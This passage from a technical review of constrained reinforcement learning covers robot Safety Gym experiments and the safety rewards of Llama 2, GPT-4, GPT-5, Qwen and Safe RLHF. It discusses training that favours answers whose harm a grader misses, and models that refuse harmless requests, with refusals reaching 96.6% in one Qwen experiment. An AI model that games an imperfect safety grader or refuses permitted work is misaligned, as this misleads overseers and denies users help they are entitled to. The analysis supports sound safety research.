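| 3 | 45 | 20 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 35 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose a multiplier of 0.6 would hold the cost at the limit of 25. When the cost comes down to the limit, the multiplier is at its peak of 1.0, so the cost keeps falling. The multiplier falls only while the cost is below the limit. Returning to 0.6 takes a total shortfall of 40, for example four updates at a cost of 15. The multiplier then keeps falling until the cost rises past the limit again, by which time it is too low to hold the cost there, and the cycle repeats. In a training run that Stooke and colleagues plotted, the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

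Achiam and colleagues had seen a related failure in the running task. The robot roughly met its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could. In simpler tasks they started the multiplier at 1,000 instead of zero, which prevented violations but could substantially reduce reward.

Stooke and colleagues' remedy is a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

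$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,(J_C - d) + K_I\, I + K_D \max(J_C - J_C^{\text{prev}},\, 0)\big)$$

The integral $I$ is the running total of past excesses, and the procedure never lets it fall below zero. The proportional term responds to the current excess, and the derivative term responds to any rise in cost since the last update. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero leaves the ordinary multiplier.

The last column of the table uses $K_P = 0.02$. For the same costs, the weight starts higher and begins to fall before the cost reaches the limit. In real training, the higher early weight would also lower the cost sooner, so less excess would build up.

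Stooke and colleagues also derive the damping mathematically, for a simplified problem in which cost must equal the limit. With a single adjustable parameter $x$ and an excess cost $g(x)$, training follows

$$\ddot{x} + \big(A + \beta\, g'(x)^2\big)\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\,g'(x) = 0$$

where the dots are rates of change over training. This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term, whose strength $\alpha$ is the multiplier's step size, pulls the cost towards the limit. The middle term acts as friction, and $A$ depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost. The proportional term, with strength $\beta$, adds friction and never removes any.

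The ordinary multiplier produced oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the Safety Gym courses tested. Tests on a hard course with a four-legged robot and a limit of 50 used values of $K_I$ spanning several orders of magnitude. Adding a proportional term with $K_P$ of 0.25 or 1 reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise when $K_I$ was above 0.0001, and reward stayed relatively high when $K_I$ was below 0.1. On another course, a multiplier with $K_I = 0.1$ and no proportional term also removed the oscillation, but the weight swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. With $K_I = 0.001$ and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady and reward stayed high.

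These results concern stability more than caution, because a well-tuned controller holds the cost near the limit without adding a margin below it. Some of the tests also used loose limits, allowing up to 200 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode.

### Limiting the probability of a bad episode

In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that a limit on average cost treats rare severe events the same as frequent mild ones. For example, Safety Gym's limit of 25 would let a robot spend one out of every 40 episodes entirely inside hazards.

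In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) instead limit the probability that an episode's total cost $C$ exceeds a cost limit $\ell$. They allow a probability of at most 2%. Their method, Canary, extends CPO.

Counting bad episodes is a noisy way to enforce such a limit. At a 2% rate, a batch of 100 episodes contains two bad ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Canary instead uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost over all episodes, together with Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution:

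$$P(C \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell - \mu)^2}$$

For the right-hand side to be at most 2%, the mean cost must be at least 7 standard deviations below the limit. If costs followed a normal distribution, about 2.05 standard deviations would be enough.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary in three environments, with 30 training runs in each. EcoAnt is a four-legged robot with a limited battery, PointGoal is a version of the Safety Gym task, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy squares to avoid. The table compares Canary with CPO, which here limited the share of bad episodes directly, and with CVaR-CPO, which limits the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes. All figures come from the second half of training.

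| Environment | Method | Episodes over the cost limit | Runs at or below 2% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
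| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Canary kept 82 of its 90 runs below the 2% limit. Unconstrained PPO exceeded the cost limit in 31% to 69% of episodes. The spread of the IcyLake results implies that at least one of Canary's eight failed runs missed by a wide margin, exceeding the cost limit in roughly 10% of episodes or more.

Canary also earned the least reward of the three methods in every environment. CPO earned 2.5 times as much on EcoAnt and three times as much on PointGoal, though some of the extra reward came from breaking the limit. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO kept the same share of runs within the limit as Canary and earned more reward, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

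Tangri and Calliess trace Canary's caution to two sources. The first, "inequality slack", comes from Cantelli's inequality, which makes the limit stricter because it has to hold for every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. The second, "optimizer slack", arises when training stops short of even this stricter limit and gives up reward that the limit would have allowed.

None of the 60 runs on EcoAnt and PointGoal satisfied the 7-standard-deviation condition. The typical distances were 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations, respectively. Most runs still met the 2% limit comfortably, so all the slack came from the inequality. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 runs settled inside the stricter limit, so both kinds of slack contributed.

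The boundary argument applies to whatever limit the training enforces. The EcoAnt and PointGoal results are consistent with the argument, because Canary enforced a much stricter condition than the 2% limit and the robots never met that condition. The 22 IcyLake runs are better evidence that a trained policy can stop short of its boundary.

Some of this caution was necessary. If costs had been normally distributed, the chance of a bad episode on EcoAnt would have been around one in a billion, but the actual rate was about two in a thousand. A designer who assumed a normal distribution would have set far too small a margin.

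### When the safety signal is wrong

In all these experiments, the training method received the correct cost. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues tested what happens when the cost signal contains errors. Their planner searches for a sequence of moves rather than training a policy. It generates many possible sequences, discards those that appear to break a constraint, and repeats the search around the best of the rest. In the test, a simulated point had to reach a goal without touching a forbidden disk or leaving a square workspace.

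They ran each version five times. In the table, a negative clearance means that the point entered the disk.

| Safety signal | Closest distance to goal | Smallest clearance from disk |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Learned by a neural network | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Learned from only half of the workspace | 3.31 | 0.61 |
| Exact plus random noise | 3.94 | 1.00 |
| Exact, but wrong model of movement | 0.23 | −0.27 |

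The learned signal worked as well as the exact one when its training data covered the whole workspace. When the data covered only the half away from the goal, the planner treated safe areas as dangerous and stopped short of the goal. Random noise had the same effect. Violations occurred in three of five runs when the safety signal was exact but the planner wrongly predicted how fast the point would move.

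The result for noise differs from the optimizer's curse, under which selection favours options whose harm the scorer underestimates, probably because the planner rates each sequence by its worst step. One false alarm in eight steps is therefore enough to reject a safe path. If each step has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.35, the lowest of eight readings is on average about 0.5 too low. A limit on average cost has no such bias, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel.

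The outcome for the half-trained network also depended on the fact that it happened to mark unfamiliar areas as unsafe. A network that marked them as safe could have sent the point through the disk. The experiment used one layout and five runs per signal, so it shows that errors can cause excess caution, but not how often they do.

### Differences from language models

A robot can't change how the simulator counts hazards, but fine-tuning can favour responses whose harm a cost model underestimates. Ray and colleagues address the objection that constraints only move the problem into the design of the cost function. They reply that developers can learn cost functions from human data, and conjecture that a learned rule such as "do not physically strike a human" will transfer between tasks better than a learned reward. Safety Gym's costs are hand-written, so its results don't test either claim.

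Violations during training also matter less for a language model than for a robot learning in the real world, which can hurt someone on any attempt. A developer can discard unsafe intermediate versions of a chatbot before release. Dai and colleagues also adjust a multiplier during training, so their model can still exceed the limit, but this harms users only if the developer releases a version saved while the model was over it.

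CPO's KL limit also differs from the KL penalty in RLHF because it restricts how far the policy moves in each update, rather than how far it moves from a fixed reference. Over many updates, the robot's behaviour can therefore end up far from where it started.

The robot experiments also used small networks, which made it practical to train 90 policies with one method and count the failures. A developer who can afford to fine-tune a large language model only once can't similarly estimate how often the same procedure would produce a model that breaks its limit.

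## Safety scores in the rewards of released chat models: Llama 2 to GPT-5

A company that fine-tunes a chat model must combine a helpfulness score and a safety score into one reward. Both scores come from models that make mistakes, since the company has no simulator to count violations. For Llama 2, Meta let the safety score replace the helpfulness score in risky cases. OpenAI first added a safety score to the helpfulness score and later, for GPT-5, multiplied the two. None of these rules contains a limit $d$ or adjusts a penalty weight during training as Safe RLHF does.

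### Llama 2: a switch between two scores

Meta released its Llama 2 chat models in July 2023. As *Llama 2* (2023) explains, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Both give scores from 0 to 1, and a high safety score means a safe answer. Meta also tagged the training prompts that might draw out unsafe answers. With $R_h$ for the helpfulness score and $R_s$ for the safety score, the reward was

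$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged, or if } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training then rescaled this number and subtracted a KL penalty.

Only the safety score counts on a tagged prompt, while on an untagged prompt it counts only if it is below 0.15. Meta measured a recall of 0.55 for this threshold on its safety test set, so 45 of every 100 unsafe answers were not flagged. The precision, the share of flagged answers that were unsafe, was 0.89.

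The 45 missed answers matter most on untagged prompts. On a tagged prompt, an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.3 gets a reward of only 0.3. On an untagged prompt, the same answer gets its full helpfulness score, and making it safer would not raise the reward.

Training can also lower the recall without any change in the scorer. Suppose a model starts with 100 unsafe answers to untagged prompts, and the threshold flags 55. If training removes nine-tenths of the flagged kind and none of the others, about 50 unsafe answers remain and the threshold flags only 5 or 6 of them, so recall falls from 55% to about 11%. Unsafe answers to untagged prompts were presumably rare, because Meta had tagged the prompts it considered risky, so few may have gone unflagged.

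Meta tried to keep its scorers accurate by collecting new human comparisons of answers from its latest models every week. It also compared its scores with those of a reward model trained on more varied public data, and saw no sign that the two were diverging.

Precision is probably lower on ordinary prompts. About 44% of the answers in Meta's safety comparisons were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the two published figures imply a false positive rate of about 5%. At that rate, most flags would be false alarms wherever unsafe answers are rare, as in the earlier example of 1,000 responses. The false positive rate on everyday questions was probably lower, because a safe answer to an alarming prompt is harder to recognise as safe than an ordinary answer such as a recipe.

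### Rule-based rewards: an added score

According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used a different method since it launched GPT-4, including in GPT-4o mini. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how it works. They break a safety policy into propositions, which are short statements about an answer that are either true or false. For example, the answer contains an apology, criticises the user or complies with the request. A language model called the grader estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The reward is then

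$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the helpfulness score, $\phi_i$ is one of the grader's probabilities and $w_i$ is its weight. Some of the $\phi_i$ combine several propositions into a class, such as "ideal" or "disallowed". A negative weight on disallowed content is a soft penalty of the linear kind. The rules also depend on the request, so a refusal raises the reward when the policy calls for one and lowers it when the user asked for something harmless.

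Mu and colleagues did not choose the weights by repeated training runs. They generated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, ranked them by the policy, and fitted the weights to reproduce the ranking. For a better answer $a$ and a worse answer $b$, the fitting procedure minimises the average of

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(b) - R_{\text{tot}}(a)\big)$$

This is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 3 points to an answer with disallowed instructions and 1 point to a polite refusal. The refusal must then score at least 3 points more than the other answer on the rules to lead by 1 point overall.

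Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, which avoids much of the tuning effort that Ramirez and colleagues object to. It also bases the size of the penalty on the helpfulness score it has to outweigh. To the extent that the fit succeeds, it ranks the sample answers correctly, but it doesn't limit how often the trained model gives unsafe ones. The balance can also change when a developer adds another reward, as it did in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

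The researchers compared three large models. One was trained on helpfulness data alone, one on helpfulness data and human safety labels, and one with the rule-based reward. Members of the team rated the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers also ran an automated test on a larger set of prompts.

| Training | Unsafe, human ratings | Needless refusals, human ratings | Unsafe, automated | Needless refusals, automated |
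|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| Human safety labels | 0.0% | 15.3% | 1.0% | 15.6% |
| Rule-based reward | 2.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.1% |

In the human ratings, the model trained with the rule-based reward refused needlessly about 12 percentage points less often than the model trained on human labels, but it gave unsafe answers 2.7 points more often. Mu and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in an F1 score that weights them equally, and the rule-based model scores 97.1 to the other's 91.7. A developer worried about weapons instructions might reasonably prefer the model trained on human labels, which gave no unsafe answers.

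They also tried setting the weights by hand. With weights ten times larger than their basic set, the model was about as safe as the one trained on human labels and refused far fewer harmless requests, though still more than the model with fitted weights.

The automated test used the same propositions as the training reward, which could make the rule-based model look safer than it is. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the test rated 4.0% of the rule-based model's answers unsafe, compared with 30.7% of the helpfulness-only model's. Llama Guard 2, a separate classifier from Meta, rated 4.8% and 14.3% unsafe, a much smaller improvement. The two results probably differ mostly because the automated test is stricter on the helpfulness-only model, since the model trained on human labels shows a similar pattern and wasn't trained on the propositions.

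### Refusing harmless requests

OpenAI's first model trained with human safety labels got a perfect safety score, but it also refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. Mu and colleagues traced the problem to the comparison data, where only a third of the harmless prompts included a refusal marked as a bad answer. The reward model therefore scored refusals almost as highly as helpful replies, even though safety data made up only 1% of its training set. The 15.3% in the table comes from a second model, trained after the researchers added more examples of refusals marked as bad.

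A strict threshold creates the same pressure. If Meta had raised its threshold above 0.15, the reward would have caught more unsafe answers, but more harmless answers would also have received a low safety score in place of a high helpfulness score. On those prompts, the model could have gotten a higher reward by refusing.

Meta measured needless refusals while increasing the safety data from zero to about 100,000 examples, alongside 900,000 examples for helpfulness. Average safety scores rose, average helpfulness scores stayed level, and needless refusals became more common. The rate of needless refusals reached only about 0.05% on ordinary prompts, but it was much higher on a set of 210 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. An average helpfulness score can miss these refusals because they are concentrated in a few unusual prompts.

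The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the developers of the Qwen models, gives the clearest demonstration. They trained a small model with a reward of 1 for an answer that their classifier labelled safe and 0 for any other. The share of safe answers, as judged by a larger Qwen model, rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, and refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Most of the 2,210 test prompts were harmful, so many of these refusals were correct, but 210 of the prompts were harmless. If the refusal rate covers the whole set, the model answered only about 75 prompts. Even if all of those were harmless, it refused about 135 other harmless prompts.

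The Qwen developers then changed the reward so that an unsafe answer could earn at most −10, a refusal could earn at most −5, and any other answer earned its helpfulness score. Refusals fell to 5.3%. The larger Qwen model now classified 86.5% of answers as safe, while WildGuard, another classifier, classified 98.1% as safe.

### GPT-5: multiplying the scores

OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail, using two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. o3 fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Such requests are called dual-use because the same information can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

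For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI switched to a method it calls safe-completion training, which scores the answer instead of guessing the user's intent. The reward for answer $i$ is

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score $s_i$ is 1 for an answer that fully follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness score $h_i$ is high if the answer does what the user asked or declines with a clear explanation and useful alternatives.

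Writing the harm score as $c = 1 - s$ shows how this differs from a subtracted penalty:

$$h\,s = h - h\,c$$

Multiplying the helpfulness score by the safety score penalizes harm linearly, with the answer's helpfulness as the weight. Each unit of measured harm therefore lowers the reward more for a very helpful answer than for a vague one. An answer with a severe violation gets no reward however helpful it is, whereas with a fixed weight it could still get some if it were helpful enough.

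The product has drawbacks too. A severe violation and a safe but useless answer both earn zero, so the reward doesn't push the model toward the useless answer. It therefore matters that a refusal with good advice can score well on helpfulness. The product also has no penalty weight to raise, so if the model is too permissive, the developer has to make the safety grader stricter.

Multiplication also doesn't protect against a grader that misses violations. Suppose a harmful answer has a helpfulness score of 1, and the grader gives it a safety score of 0 when it detects the harm and 1 when it doesn't. If a safe alternative gets a reward of 0.5, the harmful answer gets a higher reward on average whenever the grader detects the harm less than half the time.

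### Results for GPT-5

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version, with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They used an automated grader, and GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on openly malicious ones.

The remaining failures were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of them harmless, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's, including 3.7% rated highly harmful. Even if both models had given unsafe answers equally often, GPT-5 Thinking would have given about two-thirds fewer answers at these levels of harm. This fits the reward, which falls gradually as violations become more severe.

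However, o3 and GPT-5 differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so some of the improvement may not come from the reward. The researchers therefore trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model did better than the refusal-trained one on dual-use prompts and about the same on others, except that it did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal acts. On the biological prompts it was equally safe and about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

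Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the smaller safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for its refusal-trained counterpart. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and its counterpart more helpful in 30%. They also rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's.

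These comparisons support safe-completion training as a whole. They don't show that multiplying the scores works better than subtracting a penalty, because the safe-completion models also learned from different example answers. Testing that directly would require comparing models that differ only in the reward formula.

### One borderline answer under each rule

Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars without a key. The model could decline and explain how to protect a car, give an overview that includes a few practical details, or give full instructions. All scores in the table are invented. The added score is based on a single grader probability that the response contains disallowed content, instead of the full set of propositions. This probability equals one minus the safety score.

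| | Refusal with advice | Borderline overview | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Safety score | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 rule, untagged prompt | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 rule, tagged prompt | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Added score, weight 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Added score, weight 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Product | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.2 |

Under Llama 2's rule, which response gets the highest reward depends on whether the prompt is tagged as a safety prompt. Without the tag, full instructions get the highest reward, because their safety score of 0.2 is just above the threshold. If the safety score is instead added to the helpfulness score, the borderline overview gets a higher reward than the refusal at any safety weight below 1.

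The overview's product is only slightly higher than the refusal's. If the overview's safety score were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the refusal would win by 0.5 to 0.45. An error of 0.1 in the safety grader's score can therefore change which of these two answers training encourages, even though the product for the full instructions is clearly lower.

### Rewards described in 2026

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training on harmful, harmless and ambiguous prompts. One judge scored the answers to all of them, and safety tasks made up a fixed 5% of the training mix. By contrast, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, takes its RLHF reward from a single public reward model and adjusts that reward only for length.

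Researchers still use both added and multiplied safety scores. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) follows OpenAI's rule-based approach, with a maximum safety reward of 1.5 on harmful prompts and 0.5 on sensitive ones. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) multiplies safety by helpfulness, both to train models and to evaluate them. Under its safety policy for a language-learning service, one training method gave an average safety score of 0.990 and a helpfulness score of 3.99, while another gave 0.825 and 4.71. The less safe model had the higher combined score, at 3.88 against 3.65.

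Reflection also found that needless refusals depend on the model's size, not only on the reward. In early versions, enlarging the safety-trained model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and method, cut needless refusals by 48.7% in relative terms but also lowered the pass rate on harmful requests by 3.1%.

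## Safe RLHF: a learned harm score with an adjustable penalty

The companies fix the balance between helpfulness and safety in their rewards before training starts. Safe RLHF instead sets a limit on the average harm score and adjusts the penalty weight during training to meet that limit. A team at Peking University described the method in 2023 and presented it at a conference in 2024. Many later papers on constrained fine-tuning start from its problem statement and compare their results with its models.

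### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label each answer safe or unsafe before ranking answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violations, self-harm and financial crime.

Crowdworkers agreed with each other somewhat more often when they ranked helpfulness and safety separately, 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Random picks from a pair would agree half the time, so the workers still disagreed a lot, even though the team had tested about 200 candidate workers and kept the best 70.

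### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The cost model learns from both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. For a prompt $x$ with a more harmful response $y_1$ and a less harmful response $y_2$, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_1)-c(x,y_2)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_1\,c(x,y_1)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_2\,c(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $s$ is $+1$ for a response labelled unsafe and $-1$ for one labelled safe. The ranking part, on the left, pushes the more harmful response's score above the other's. The remaining two terms form the classification part, which pushes unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. For instance, a response labelled unsafe adds 0.13 to the classification part if its score is $+2$ and 2.13 if its score is $-2$.

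Rankings alone could not set a limit because they only compare responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt would leave the ranking loss unchanged, so no particular score would separate safe responses from unsafe ones. Dai and colleagues tested this by training a cost model on only the first round's rankings. It ranked 69.5% of pairs correctly but put only 55.4% of responses on the correct side of zero. The full cost model ranked 74.5% of pairs correctly and put 95.6% of responses on the correct side.

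Labels alone also worked badly. When Dai and colleagues used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, the language model's harmlessness improved much less. One likely reason is that a classifier isn't trained to tell which of two unsafe responses is worse, so its output is little help in making an unsafe response less harmful.

The classification part also relates the score to the probability that a response is unsafe. Dai and colleagues imagine a response on the line between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero, and treat each safety label as a comparison with it. A response with cost $c$ then has a probability $\sigma(c)$ of being unsafe, which is 50% at zero, about 5% at $-3$ and 0.7% at $-5$. The real scores need not match these probabilities, and Pandit and colleagues construct an example in which the ranking part pushes the score of a response labelled safe above zero.

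### What an average limit gives up

Dai and colleagues' switch from a limit on every response to a limit on the average can hide a lot of harm. Suppose 90% of a model's responses have a cost of $-5$ and the other 10% have a cost of $+20$. The average is

$$0.9 \times (-5) + 0.1 \times 20 = -2.5$$

so the model meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is clearly harmful. The harmful share could double to 20% before the average reached zero.

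The limit also allows more harmful responses when the safe ones score lower. If training lowered the safe responses' scores from $-5$ to $-10$, the average would stay at or below zero with up to a third of all responses harmful. Users would gain almost nothing from the lower scores, because a response at $-5$ is already very likely to be safe.

Peng, Guo and colleagues call this effect "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) and show that it occurs in practice. They started with a language model whose average harm score was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average did not make it safer. Such a limit also doesn't restrict how severe the worst responses can be.

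### Alternating updates

Safe RLHF training repeats four steps:

1. The language model writes two responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model and the cost model score each response.
3. PPO, one of the algorithms from the robot experiments, adjusts the language model to increase a weighted combination of the scores.
4. The procedure updates a moving average of the cost and then raises or lowers the multiplier.

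Written for a whole response, the combination in step 3 is

$$\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{1+\lambda} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ makes the weights on reward and cost add up to 1. At $\lambda = 1$ each has half the weight, and at $\lambda = 4$ the cost has 80%. A rising multiplier therefore shifts weight from reward to cost without making the updates larger overall. The KL penalty keeps the same weight, $\beta = 0.1$, because Dai and colleagues subtract it from the reward and also add it to the cost. If they only subtracted it from the reward, a high multiplier would weaken the pull towards the reference model. An extra term, left out here, trains the model to keep reproducing example answers from its earlier fine-tuning.

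The multiplier follows a modified version of the usual rule:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar{c} - d)$$

The rule updates the logarithm of the multiplier, as in the later Safe RLHF-V. In this version, the multiplier changes much faster when it is already high. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.01 and an average cost 2 points above the limit, one update raises a multiplier of 5 to about 5.53, but a multiplier of 0.1 to only 0.1002. At that excess, going from 0.1 back to 1 would take about 450 updates. If a model stayed well inside its limit long enough for the multiplier to fall to 0.1, the penalty would recover slowly when harmful responses returned.

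### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that follows instructions and produces both harmful and harmless answers. They put it through three rounds of Safe RLHF, which produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, they collected responses from the latest model, had crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the language model.

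Starting in the second round, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming, and added the successful prompts to the training set. In some attacks they asked the model to play a role, and in others they asked for the advantages of something harmful. They also found answers that were only partly safe. In one, Beaver-v1 declined to name an ideal murder weapon but discussed several options while refusing.

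| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Prompts from red-teaming | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Response pairs with both unsafe | 44% | 21% | 6% |
| Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The share of pairs in which both responses were unsafe fell sharply as the language model improved, although the mix of prompts also changed. The later cost models therefore had fewer harmful examples to learn from. Their lower accuracy may also reflect harder cases, since the red-team prompts had already drawn unsafe responses from the language model.

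The stricter limit of $-3$ in the later rounds acts as a safety margin. In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues describe it as a setting "to overshoot the constraint". The size of the margin is hard to interpret because each round used a new cost model, so a score of $-3$ may not mean the same thing from one round to the next.

The three rounds together cost about $70,000 for labelling and $120,000 for training equipment. Collecting and checking the labels took about three weeks per round, while the fine-tuning took 10 to 20 hours.

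### Fewer harmful responses

Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The prompts included questions written for the 14 harm categories and a held-out tenth of the red-team prompts, so both rates are probably much higher than they would be on ordinary users' prompts. Alpaca-7B, the starting model, was also unusually unsafe.

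Beaver-v3 also became more helpful. Dai and colleagues had people compare responses from two models and converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Beaver-v3 scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 points higher on harmlessness. Under the usual Elo formula, people would prefer Beaver-v3's response about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% of the time for harmlessness. GPT-4, used as a second judge, also rated Beaver-v3 well ahead on both.

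This result depends on the human labels because the cost model is not accurate enough to confirm it. For evaluation, Dai and colleagues trained a unified cost model on data from all three rounds, and it classified 85.83% of responses correctly. According to the human labels, about 24 or 25 of every 1,000 responses from Beaver-v3 are harmful. If the cost model is equally accurate on safe and harmful responses, it would correctly flag 21 of these but also flag about 138 safe ones, giving a harmful rate of about 16%.

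Human labels also contain errors. During data collection, the researchers accepted a batch of labels if they agreed with at least 90% of a sample, so the 2.45% rate is well below the 10% disagreement they allowed. Labelling errors could make the true rate several times higher or lower, but they could hardly explain the fall from 53%.

The evaluation covers only single questions and answers. Dai and colleagues list longer conversations as future work and recommend additional checks before and after the model responds.

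### Seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues tested whether adjusting the multiplier helped by training models with fixed penalty weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They measured how often each model's responses beat Alpaca-7B's on helpfulness and on harmlessness. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness too strongly, and weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too strongly. The models trained with weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but improved less than the Safe RLHF model.

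This fits the complaint by Ramirez and colleagues that fixed weights are hard to tune. It is also a little surprising. In theory, once the adjustable multiplier finds the right value, training with that value as a fixed weight from the start should lead to the same best policy.

The advantage of Safe RLHF must therefore come from the search or from how training proceeds. The best fixed weight might lie between two of those tested, such as 1 and 2. A changing weight may also help a network that never reaches the theoretical optimum, for example by reducing harm early and then concentrating on helpfulness. If each weight was tried in only one run, the advantage could also be due to chance. A finer search over fixed weights, with several runs of each, would help separate these explanations.

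An adjustable multiplier also has its own settings. Between rounds, Dai and colleagues changed the limit, the starting multiplier (1, then 0.5, then 1) and the multiplier's step size (0.01, then 0.04 in both later rounds). The limit has a more direct meaning than a penalty weight, but they still had to choose it.

### Where the models settled

If the limit is binding, a fully optimised model should have an average cost exactly at the limit. The published results suggest that at least the first Beaver model stopped well short of it.

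In the first round, the limit was zero. The published training curves cover about 300 steps, and the average-cost axis runs from about 2 down to $-6$, so the average apparently fell several points below the limit. Dai and colleagues say the multiplier decreases once the model meets the limit, which keeps training from pushing harmlessness too far. But a lower multiplier still penalises harm, and under the logarithmic rule the multiplier never reaches zero. Training may have ended before the multiplier was low enough for the cost to rise back to the limit.

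An outside measurement supports the same conclusion. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, scored responses from Beaver-v1 and from models they had trained themselves, with five responses to each of 2,000 prompts. Their method, C-DPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without reinforcement learning. For each value of the multiplier $\lambda$, they used $r - \lambda c$ to choose the preferred response in each pair, then ran DPO on the new pairs.

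The last column below is a rough estimate that treats the reported spread as a standard deviation and assumes a normal distribution.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost | Spread of cost | Estimated share above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness only | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 | 75% |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 | 49% |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 | 22% |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 | 13% |

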